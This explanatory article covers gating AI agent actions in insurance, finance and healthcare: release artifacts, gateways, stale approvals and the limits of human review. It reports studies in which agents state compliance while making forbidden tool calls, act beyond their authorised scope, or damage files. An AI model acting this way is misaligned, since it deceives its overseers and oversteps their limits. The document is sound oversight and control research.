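# High-assurance gating of AI agent actions in finance, law and healthcare

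## What it means to gate an agent's action

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and calls tools to reach a goal that a person has set. Some tools only read information, such as an insurance policy or a court docket. Others change something outside the agent, such as a bank balance, a patient's medication order or a court file. Gating an agent's actions means checking an operation the agent proposes before it takes effect, and letting it through only if the check succeeds. Gating matters most in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, where a payment, a dose or a filing is often hard to undo.

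An *action* here means one operation with all its parameters specified, such as paying $4,800 to a particular claimant, on a particular claim, into a particular account. Its *effect* is the change it makes in the outside world, which in this example is the money leaving the insurer's bank. Ordinary software always runs between the agent's proposal and the effect, and a gate can go there.

### From a request to a tool call

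A language model on its own only produces text. To give it tools, a developer writes a short description of each tool and its parameters, and sends these to the model with the user's request. An insurer might describe a tool called `pay_claim` that takes a claim number, a payee and an amount. To request a payment, the model replies with a structured block containing the tool's name and a value for each parameter. The insurer's software reads the block, contacts the payment system and sends the result back to the model, which then calls another tool or writes its answer.

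A gate has to sit wherever the tool runs. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks tool calling into five steps and has the application execute the code. One of its example tools issues refunds. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop and says the model "never runs anything on its own". For web search and a few other tools, however, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the developer usually sees the call only after it has finished.

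Developers can also force a call to match the tool's description, so that the amount is always a number and no field is missing. This checks only the call's form, so the call can still name the wrong claimant.

### What a model writes and what it calls

An agent's reply can contain both a sentence for the user and a tool call. A sample response in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, for example, has a sentence promising to check the weather and, as a separate item, a call to the weather tool. The software acts on the call, so a filter that reads only the sentence does not check the action.

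What a model writes and the tool calls it makes can contradict each other. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and asked them to do things that each field's rules forbid. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it called the tools to query and export clinical data. All six models produced such contradictions. When the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before any request) told the models to verify authorisation before every call, 219 cases remained, a few per cent of the runs with that prompt. The count excludes runs in which a model made the forbidden call without objecting.

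Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five openly available models matched requests, once as plain chat and once with tools attached. Depending on the model, between 10 and 52 per cent of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The worst performer, Qwen3-14B, refused 75 per cent of harmful requests in chat, so its refusals there were a poor guide to its actions. The models are small compared with the leading commercial systems, and the researchers did not execute the tool calls. The tool versions of the prompts also named specific tools, while the chat versions did not, so wording may account for part of the difference between chat and tool use.

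Written refusals do sometimes carry over to tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot that further trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals. Three combinations of model and training recipe gave evidence that the refusals extended to tool calls. Two other models also stopped calling tools for harmless requests. An operator who wants to rely on refusal has to test it on tool calls for each model.

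The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), defines unauthorised actions as those outside an agent's permitted scope or authority. Cartagena and Teixeira report that all six models they tested in 2026 took such actions, at least against mock tools.

### The $4,800 payout

An agent can also go wrong without any harmful request. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claim payouts below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim at $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires senior approval. The agent's approval was valid when given, but a payment that relies on it would now break the rules. The example is hypothetical, and two of the paper's four authors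 use addresses at runctrl.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in the kind of control they propose.

The estimate is only one of the things that can change after a claim is approved. Bhadane and colleagues list facts, evidence, policy and authority. The insurer might lower the limit to $4,000, withdraw the agent's right to approve storm claims, or discover that the repair invoice belongs to another house. Someone might also edit the payee's account number. In each case, the claim is still marked "approved" in its file.

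A check at the moment of payment catches the new estimate if it reads the claim file. If it reads only the payment instruction, it may find the old figure of $4,800, which is below the limit, and approve the payment.

The payout also illustrates three properties that are easy to confuse. An action is *authorised* if the rules and the people with authority currently permit it. It is *correct* if it is the right thing to do given the true facts, which here means that the claimant is owed that sum. It is *carried out* if the effect happened as specified, once, to the right payee. If software misreads a repair bill of $1,800 as $4,800, the payout is authorised but incorrect. If the loss really is $7,200 and the agent pays that sum before a senior adjuster has signed, the payout is correct but unauthorised. And if the payment system's confirmation gets lost and the software tries again, the claimant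 can be paid twice for a payout that was both authorised and correct.

### Four requirements, before, at and after the action

High-assurance gating places four requirements on an action like this one. Before the action, the system must have a *release artifact*, a verifiable record that names one exact action and the conditions under which it may go ahead. At the moment of action, a *gateway* that holds the credentials for the payment system, and is the only route to the payment, checks the call against the release artifact before carrying it out. From the proposal onward, an *evidence record* keeps the proposal, inputs, policy version, approvals, decision and result. After the action, someone performs *reconciliation* by comparing the authorised actions with the effects in an independent record, such as the bank's ledger, and resolving every difference.

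| When | What happens to the claim | What the gate adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | The agent proposes to pay $4,800 and the rule permits it | A release artifact names the claim, the payee, the amount and the estimate behind it |
| Before | The revised estimate of $7,200 arrives | The release artifact no longer fits the claim |
| At | The agent calls the payment tool | The gateway holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior adjuster |
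| At | The adjuster approves a new amount | A new release artifact replaces the old one and the gateway pays once |
| After | The bank posts the payment | Reconciliation matches the ledger entry to the new release artifact |

Each row adds to the evidence record. *Escalation* means holding an action until a person decides on it. If the gateway cannot reach a decision, for example because the claims system is down, it should hold or refuse the payment, which engineers call *failing closed*. IMDA recommends the same default when human supervisors are unreachable.

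The last step may still be needed even with a good gateway. Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 hand-written cases through their controller, and in 15 of them an approval went stale. The controller held 14 of the affected actions. In the remaining case, the facts changed after the action had left the controller but before it took effect outside, so the action could only be compensated for. They wrote both the rules and the cases, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a working insurer. But the same sequence of events is possible with any payment that takes time to settle.

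### Three weaker arrangements

An insurer could try to get the same protection with less effort by writing the limit into the agent's system prompt, but how well that works depends heavily on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared a neutral system prompt with one that contained explicit safety reminders. With the reminders, the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe calls fell from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma-3-27B and from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Among the six models Cartagena and Teixeira tested, the wording of the system prompt changed the share of runs free of forbidden calls by 21 to 57 percentage points. IMDA accordingly prefers access controls that prevent a call over instructions telling the model not to make it.

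Ordinary logging has a different weakness. It records the $4,800 payment only when the money is already on its way. Cartagena and Teixeira compared software that logged every violation without intervening with software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted forbidden calls at the same rate in both conditions, but blocking reduced leaks of personal data. A routine log may also lack information a reviewer would want later. It might record the time, tool and amount, but not the estimate or the version of the rule that applied.

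A general permission to use a tool is the hardest of these to tell from a gate, because it does block some calls. It determines whether the agent may use the payment system at all, but not whether it may pay this claim, in this amount, today. The permission does not change when the estimate rises to $7,200. Bhadane and colleagues distinguish the technical right to call a system from what they call business standing. In their second example, a junior underwriter has the system access to approve a commercial property policy but lacks the standing, because an insured value of $8.2 million needs a senior signature. IMDA counts this among the field's open problems, because current authorisation systems typically work with fixed scopes, while agents need permissions that change with context and risk.

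### The older ideas behind gating

Each of the four requirements has a long history outside AI. Banks split a sensitive transaction between a *maker*, who enters it, and a *checker*, who approves it, so that one person's mistake or fraud is not enough to move money. An agent is a maker, and when the payout is below $5,000 there is no human checker, so the roles stay separate only if something other than the model applies the rule. In the design of Bhadane and colleagues, fixed rules produce the decision without a call to a model, and an engineer, not the agent, keeps the list of actions that need a decision.

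The gateway derives from the *reference monitor*, a concept used in computer security since the early 1970s. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. Programs must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. The requirement that nothing bypasses it, called *complete mediation*, tends to be the hardest to meet in a firm with many old systems. If a clerk's console or a second payment system can also release claim money, the gateway controls only some of the payments. Bhadane and colleagues therefore exclude such routes from their guarantee.

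The term "reconciliation" comes from bookkeeping. A bookkeeper compares the firm's ledger with the bank's statement, line by line, and explains each item that appears in only one of them. The comparison is useful because someone outside the firm kept the statement. It reveals double and unauthorised payments, but only after the money has moved.

### What "high assurance" claims

In engineering, assurance means grounds for confidence that somebody else can examine. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, writes about structural analysis, but the starting point also applies to payments. A dependable system is one that people can justifiably trust, and the justification is evidence attached to each piece of work. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, calls an assurance claim without evidence "merely a promise". Koch's test is whether a third party can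 later determine which policy applied, whether the check ran, and who was responsible for the decision. For the payout, an auditor should be able to establish from the record which estimate, limit and approval the gateway used, without relying on the insurer's word.

That auditor would also have to examine the conditions under which the gate works. Bhadane and colleagues prove that every action their controller lets through has a current permission. The proof assumes that every registered action passes through the controller, every relevant change reaches the controller's log in time, nobody alters the stored records, and no change can occur between the final check and the payment. All four assumptions are about an insurer's systems, and a reviewer can test them.

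A gate also needs a rule that software can apply before the agent acts. Koch considers a purchasing agent whose orders above EUR 5,000 need human approval, and finds that rule well suited to a check at the moment of action. The agent must also rank suppliers fairly, but this takes judgement, so Koch finds it poorly suited to such a check and leaves it to design, audit and human review.

None of this shows that the decision was right. Tan notes that a recorded human acceptance gives work authority without making it correct, and that a check can apply a written rule perfectly even when the rule leaves out part of what the organisation wanted. If the insurer's only rule is a limit of $5,000 per claim, a gateway that enforces it flawlessly will still approve two claims of $4,800 for the same burst pipe.

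## Release artifacts: authorising one exact action

A release artifact must be specific enough that a payment to anyone other than the approved payee fails the gateway's check. It must also list the facts and rules behind the approval, so that software can detect when they have changed.

### What the record contains

An insurer could fill in a release artifact for the $4,800 payout as follows. The version number and time limits are made up.

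| Field | For the $4,800 payout | Why it is there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action in canonical form, with its hash | Pay $4,800 to one named claimant, on one claim, into one account number | A change to the amount or account gives a different hash |
| The mandate | The insurer's instruction to the agent to settle storm claims | It ties the payment to a task that someone with authority set |
| The policy version | Payout rules, version 12, with the $5,000 limit | The gateway can tell whether the rules have changed since |
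| Required evidence and its freshness | The loss estimate, the repair invoice, and an account check less than seven days old | An approval is only as current as the facts behind it |
| Approvals | The agent's approval, plus a senior adjuster's where the rules require one | An auditor can see who decided, and on what authority |
| Expiry | Six o'clock the same evening | It limits how long a forgotten approval stays usable |
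| Single-use identifier | A number that no other payout has | The gateway can recognise a second attempt |

Two designs have broadly these fields. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies EBL-Core. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, in which the approval also states what the action may change and what must stay the same. For example, permission to mark an invoice as paid does not cover a notification that the database automatically creates at the same moment.

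A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one digit of the data changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct two different actions with the same hash. An approver can therefore approve the hash of a payment, and the gateway can compute the hash of the payment it is about to make and compare it with the approved one.

Harmless differences in wording also change a hash, so software first rewrites each action in a *canonical form*, meaning one fixed way of writing it. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and their tools, gives an example in which an agent might call a tool to "deploy" the service "payments" to "prod", or to "release" the target "payments" to "production". Both calls reduce to the same canonical action and so get the same hash. Omitting a detail from the canonical form can be dangerous.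 If an insurer's form omits the account number, two payments that differ only in the account get the same hash.

The person approving must also see the action that the hash describes. The agent feature in TYPO3, an open-source system for managing websites, did not always ensure this. According to TYPO3's design record *ADR-132*, one approval screen compared a hash of the agent's pending step with the step the reviewer had seen. A second interface sent back only the run's identifier and a yes or no, so it could approve a step it had never displayed. The developers fixed this by using the same hash calculation for the display and the check, though this does not ensure that the reviewer reads the screen carefully.

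### Access tokens, log entries and software builds

A release artifact resembles three better-known objects. The first is an access token, a credential that lets its holder call a system until it expires. The agent's token for the payment system would typically work for any claim, and more than once. Engineers can restrict a token to a single payment, and a grant may well take that form. The release artifact is the record that justifies issuing such a token.

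A gateway evaluates a release artifact before the action takes place, whereas a log entry describes an event for later inspection. The insurer can keep the artifact in its log, but as Wu and colleagues point out, the artifact's existence does not show that anyone issued a grant or that the payment went out. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, makes a similar distinction. It specifies a receipt for a person's signed approval of one exact action and describes this use as narrower than agent logging. An outside party could check the receipt independently of the operator's systems. Because the specification is still a draft, firms cannot yet rely on it as a common format.

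The word "release" can also lead readers to confuse a release artifact with a software build artifact. A release artifact is permission to make one payment, whereas a build artifact is the program being released, packaged so that a development team can install it on a hundred servers. A build must pass acceptance tests and quality gates before it advances. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) cites this practice as a model for checking agents' work.

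### How EBL-Core reaches a decision

EBL-Core, published in September 2026, is a list of requirements that a system must meet before it can claim to release actions in a standard way. Its designers work for a security company, Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology. At its centre is a decision function:

`Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)`

Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a company treasury that sends USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

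| Symbol | Meaning | In the transfer example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K | Root policy: rules that lower-level policy cannot relax | At most 10,000; recipient on an approved list; sufficient balance |
| P | Operational policy: everyday restrictions | At most 9,000; enough approvers have signed |
| I | Intent: a structured instruction from someone with authority | Send up to 10,000 to Alice within a set period |
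| x | Candidate action, with every parameter filled in | Send 7,500 to Alice, with a fee of at most 25 |
| Ev | Evidence | Approved-list record, ledger snapshot, approval record |
| Ctx | Context: the current state of relevant systems | Account enabled, balance 10,000 |
| t | Time of the decision | A moment inside the set period |
| d | Decision: allow or deny | Allow |
| r | Reason code | OK |
| π | Derivation: the steps that lead to the decision | All conditions hold and all three pieces of evidence are valid |

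The program that computes this function first checks that its inputs are well formed, and then that the action fits the intent. It then checks the root policy and the evidence that policy requires, followed by the operational policy and its evidence. The decision is "allow" only if every check passes. Otherwise, the reason code comes from the first check in this order that fails, so two correct implementations give the same reason for the same refusal.

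Splitting the policy in two lets a department tighten the rules but not loosen them. A transfer of 9,500 passes the root policy and fails the operational one. If the department raised its own limit to 12,000, a transfer of 11,000 would still fail, because both policies must permit it. In set notation, Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅), meaning that every action allowed under both policies would also be allowed under the root policy alone. The proof also assumes that the operational policy cannot delete or reinterpret the evidence that the root policy requires.

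Each policy generates *evidence obligations*, which are statements that particular evidence must support. The program classifies each obligation as valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict, and only "valid" satisfies it. For the insurance payout, the estimate might be missing from the file or past its permitted age, two estimates might disagree, or the program might be unable to determine the status. Each of these problems blocks the payment, but staff need to know which applies because finding a missing document takes different work from resolving a disagreement.

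The function may use only its listed inputs, so a second program can rerun the decision later from the same inputs. It cannot read another clock, look something up on the network or call a language model. If the insurer wants to use a model's opinion, it must first record that opinion as evidence.

### From decision to payment

The output goes into EBL-Core's release artifact, the *Execution Release Contract*. It holds hashes of the action, intent, evidence, context and derivation, together with the policy versions, a validity period, the issuer and an identifier. A separate component verifies the contract and, if the decision was "allow", issues a grant for that one action. The contract alone does not entitle anyone to make the payment. A refusal can also have a contract, which preserves the reason but can never lead to a grant.

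*Redemption* is the use of the grant. The gateway verifies the contract again and confirms that the grant is unspent and still within its validity period, and that the action has the same hash. Both policy versions must match exactly, the evidence and context must be identical to those in the contract, and all the conditions must still hold. The gateway then marks the grant as consumed and carries out the action in one indivisible step. Otherwise, another program could change an account balance between the check and a transfer, and the check would no longer protect the transfer. A grant also ends if it expires or is revoked, and a grant that has ended can't be used again.

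Two servers could each receive the same identifier, find it valid and pay. To prevent this double payment, they need a shared record in which only one of them can mark the grant as spent.

An insurer also cannot usually update its own database and a bank's ledger in one indivisible step, so it has to choose what happens if the system fails halfway. In EffectMatch, the software marks the approval as used before it sends anything. The approval stays used if the software then crashes, which Zhang and colleagues accept because a restart cannot create permission for a second payment. However, the claimant may have to wait while someone finds out whether the first payment went through. In Salas's *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), the system records the decision and the payment instruction together, under an identifier that stays the same across retries, and returns the earlier answer to a repeated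 request. This still depends on the bank's system recognising the repeated identifier, or on someone reconciling any difference between the two records.

### What the tests of EBL-Core cover

Wu and colleagues wrote a minimal Python implementation for one kind of financial transfer and tested it themselves. It gave the expected decision and reason in all 34 static cases, which included malformed requests, policy violations and every evidence status. It also passed 15 checks involving altered contracts, changed actions, expired or revoked grants, and attempts to obtain a grant from a refusal. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to redeem the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they raced a revocation against a redemption, and no transfer went ahead after a revocation.

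During development, the tests showed that the deciding program and the separate verifier classified an empty recipient differently, one as a malformed input and the other as a mismatch with the intent. The researchers corrected this. But the two programs share the code for canonical forms and hashes, so a mistake in that code could escape both. The single-success result also relies on a lock in one computer's memory, which is much easier to provide than agreement between an insurer's servers and a bank.

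Wu and colleagues list several things that EBL-Core does not establish:

- that the structured intent matches what the person wanted
- that the evidence is true, or that the root policy is correct
- that every route to the effect passes through the gateway
- that the tool carries out the approved action faithfully
- that the result in the outside world is correct

If software misreads an instruction and puts the wrong recipient into the intent, EBL-Core can detect a later substitution of that recipient but not the original mistake.

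### When an approval goes stale

An approval is stale when something it relied on has changed. An expiry time helps, but it is crude. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines five simulated systems that adjust their own settings while running. After the same delay, between 5.3 and 48.4 per cent of verdicts had changed, depending on the system. A time limit that is safe for one kind of decision may therefore be far too long for another.

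Revocation leaves a different gap, because it works only if somebody withdraws the approval. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) distinguishes withdrawing a permission from changing the thing it applies to. Software that checked only for withdrawals passed every cancellation test but failed every test in which the underlying state changed while the action was waiting. In the payout example, the repair shop that revises its estimate has no reason to know an approval exists.

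Human review makes the wait longer. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a ten-credit budget with nine credits already spent when an action goes to a person for approval. While that action waits, another spends the last credit. Approval may have been right when the review began, but a fresh check must now refuse the action unless the system reserved a credit for it at the start. An insurer with a daily payout budget would face the same choice between reserving money at the start and rechecking the budget after approval.

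The gateway therefore has to compare versions at the moment of use and refuse if they differ, but refusing alone doesn't get the work done. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) compares agents that acted on a saved copy of a policy with agents that reread the current one. Agents using the saved copy took a wrong action in 120 of 240 evaluations, compared with only one for agents that reread the policy. Checking versions after the reread blocked wrong actions but could also hold back actions that the current policy allowed.

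Salas proposes that when the central service refuses out-of-date work, the worker must rerun it. The service sends the worker the reason for the refusal and the current state. The worker discards the attempt and anything built on it, loads the current rules and facts, and restarts from a point that is still valid. It then submits a new attempt under the same task identifier. The worker may not relabel its old result as current, even if it expects the same answer again.

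The rule comes from *optimistic concurrency control*, a database method that Kung and Robinson described in 1981. Transactions run without locking the data, and each one checks at the end whether anything it read has changed. If so, it starts again. Salas extends this check to policies, permissions, and the model, prompts and tools that produced the proposal. An insurer that withdraws a faulty model can therefore stop payments the model had already proposed.

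Only relevant changes should trigger a rerun. In a synthetic supplier-registration workflow, Salas replaced a tax standard after the tax check had finished. In all three runs, the system repeated the tax check and kept the completed identity check. Bhadane and colleagues compared two ways of detecting changes in five scripted cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events after an approval. Hashing the whole case file caused 74 repeat decisions and needlessly cancelled five approvals, while tracking only the inputs used in the decision caused no repeats or cancellations.

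The narrower method is safe only if the list of inputs is complete. If nobody recorded that the payout depended on the repair shop's licence, the approval will remain valid even if the shop loses it. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the dependencies for their own cases. Where dependencies are uncertain, they recommend widening the list or sending the case to a person.

### Three changes to the payout

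Suppose the insurer has approved a $4,800 payout and issued a grant, and then the estimate in the file rises to $5,200. If the agent submits a payment of $5,200, the gateway refuses it because its hash doesn't match the approved payment's hash. A new proposal for $5,200 goes to a senior adjuster because it exceeds the $5,000 limit. If the agent instead submits the old $4,800 instruction, the hash matches, and the gateway catches the problem only because the release artifact also refers to the estimate, which has changed.

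Suppose instead that the limit drops to $4,000. The action and the evidence are unchanged, but the policy version no longer matches the one in the grant. The rerun applies the new limit and sends the claim to a senior adjuster. EBL-Core requires an exact match, so it would refuse the old grant even if the limit had risen to $6,000. This means repeating a decision whose outcome is predictable, but the gateway does not have to determine which policy changes are harmless.

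Under Salas's rule, once the central service has accepted a payment and queued it for the bank, a later policy change does not undo the acceptance. Someone has to decide to cancel the payment, if the rules allow that. The insurer therefore needs to keep the queue short.

The third change is to the payee's bank details, and the outcome depends on what the canonical form contains. If the action specifies only "pay the claimant" and the payment system looks up the account at the last moment, the hash stays the same and the money goes to the new account. EBL-Core prevents this by requiring a specific value for every parameter before the decision. With the account number in the action, a payment to the new account fails the hash check. A payment to the old account passes that check, but it should still fail if the evidence includes the payee's account record. The rerun then needs proof that the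 claimant asked for the change, since redirecting a payment is an obvious way to steal it.

Someone might also change the account number and then change it back. Bhadane and colleagues treat the old approval as permanently invalid in that case, because the log still contains the change. A gateway that compares only current values would miss it. A counter that goes up at every edit solves this, because restoring the old account number does not restore the old count. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses such a counter for an agent's authority. It advances by one to mark a new state, whether the agent has gained or lost authority, and the gateway rejects any permission that carries an earlier count.

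### A fraudulent claim with valid paperwork

Now suppose the claimant flooded the kitchen on purpose, and a repair firm involved in the scheme issued a genuine-looking invoice for $4,800. The estimate is recent and agrees with the invoice. The account belongs to the claimant, the amount is below the limit, and nothing changes between approval and payment. Every field in the release artifact is valid, so the gateway pays the fraudulent claim.

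In EBL-Core, a "valid" record satisfies a stated requirement but may still be false. Bhadane and colleagues say that their controller can establish whether required evidence is present, where it came from and whether it agrees with other recorded facts. It cannot establish that a claim is substantively correct, so it passes such questions to a person. But the controller can pass on a question only if something in the record raises it, and a well-prepared fraud may leave no such sign.

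The insurer can make the requirements harder to satisfy. It could demand an inspection by someone the claimant did not choose, or record a fraud-detection model's score and send high-scoring claims to an adjuster. Both give the gateway some evidence it can check about whether the claim is honest. A fraudster then has to deceive the inspector or the model as well, but honest claimants wait longer for their money.

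If someone discovers the fraud before the payment, the insurer can revoke the grant. If someone discovers it later, the release artifact shows which invoice and estimate the payment relied on, and investigators can search for other payouts that relied on the same repair firm.

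## Human approval: what reviewers catch and miss

When a loss estimate exceeds $5,000, the claim goes to a senior adjuster, and her approval becomes a field in the release artifact. The gateway can verify that she signed this exact payment, but not whether she opened the estimate first. The assurance her signature adds depends on what she was asked, what she could see, and how reliably people in her position notice a bad request.

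### What a signature approves

An adjuster who signs a claim may be approving the repair estimate or the payment. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) proposes *typed approvals*, which state the kind of decision they record. In its examples, which come from software for exchanging documents, one approval records that a file's formulas are intact, another that the file may be sent outside the firm, a third that someone has confirmed what appears on screen, and a fourth that the recipient has accepted the file. Each approval must also include the approver's role, the document's exact version and hash, and the time. One approval cannot substitute for another unless a written policy allows it, so an analyst who has checked the formulas in a report has not agreed to send it to a client.

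The insurer might want separate approvals for the estimate and for the payout to a particular account. If approving the estimate also authorized the payout, a thief could change the account number after the adjuster's review and receive the money under her approval.

One of Liu's products already keeps such approvals separate, but nobody has yet compared the full proposal with simpler checks. Typed approvals also show only what a person decided, and a careless reviewer can still fill in every field correctly.

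### What a reviewer needs

A review is meaningful only if the reviewer sees the exact action and the evidence for it, and has enough time and competence to judge them. The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse and must not be the person who proposed the action.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the display matters when people review an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks permission to send it. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

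| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, with the exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

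Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The gain from rearranging that information is less certain, because the estimated effect after adjustment ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Reviewers' competence also affects what they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect the automated checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, although some of that time presumably went on the repair. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether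 they had succeeded, since they rated it at four or five out of five in 79 per cent of the failures.

Authority depends partly on who decides that a review must happen. In *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design still under construction, the person or firm the agent acts for signs a mandate that states, for each permitted tool, whether a call runs automatically, waits for a person or never runs. The reviewer then sees the proposed call next to the clause that covers it. An insurer's management, rather than whoever wrote the software, would therefore decide which payouts need an adjuster's review.

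The old maker-checker rule requires the reviewer to be separate from the proposer. Many agent products break it because the person who approves each step also set the task and wants it finished.

### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes some of these conditions legal requirements for systems the Act classes as high-risk, once those rules apply. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit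 scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the payment of home insurance claims.

Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch, and automation bias can be severe even among experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic.

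An AI system's explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

Experts do better in some settings. In the randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5 per cent of a model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of its false statements, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. Unlike an adjuster who has only an "approve" button, they could also question the model, which corrected itself when they did.

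### What drug alerts show

Hospitals have studied repeated prompts for much longer than software firms have studied agents. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering system may warn of an interaction with another drug, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. Here software checks a person's proposal, rather than a person checking software's, but both alerts and approval requests interrupt a busy person for a judgement that is usually unnecessary.

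*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found alert override rates between 46 and 96 per cent. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions. One combination of blood thinners caused half of those alerts.

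A high override rate can mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are bad. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts for drugs whose warnings doctors often override, and found that only 7.3 per cent were clinically relevant, so ignoring the rest did no harm. In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68 per cent of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. Counting overrides or approvals doesn't show which were appropriate, so someone has to review a sample afterwards.

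### People approving agents' actions

The largest test of people approving agent actions is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, traditionally asks for the user's approval before running a command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for an automated reviewer it had built.

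In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond its instructions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40 per cent of the seven. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or eight seconds each. They did distinguish between actions, since 88 per cent allowed an unrequested call to confirm a flight but only 21 per cent allowed a public post about the trip. Some may have approved actions because they welcomed the extra help.

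The gap between 14 per cent caught in one study and 60 per cent in the other may partly reflect how often reviewers saw a bad request. Seven of the 18 actions Yan's participants saw were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a whole session. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, an adjuster who sees one bad payout a month is closer to the position of Anthropic's testers.

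*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight consists mostly of conceptual argument and controlled studies of artificial tasks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) instead analyses 290 reports from real use in which agents damaged files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

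### The objection from volume

Critics argue that at high volume, approval becomes a formality that mainly gives the firm someone to blame. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for what happens when agents produce requests faster than people can examine them. Reviewers begin to trust the output and approve by reflex, and eventually they lose the skill to judge it. All this can happen long before a visible failure. Every approval also records the reviewer's name, so if an adjuster has several hundred payouts to approve in a day, the record of a bad one identifies her and not the manager who set her workload.

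A better display of an agent's work can make reviewers more confident in their mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new display and tested it with 12 people. They found errors faster, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The paper describes the usual practice, listing an agent's steps, as creating "an illusion of accountability".

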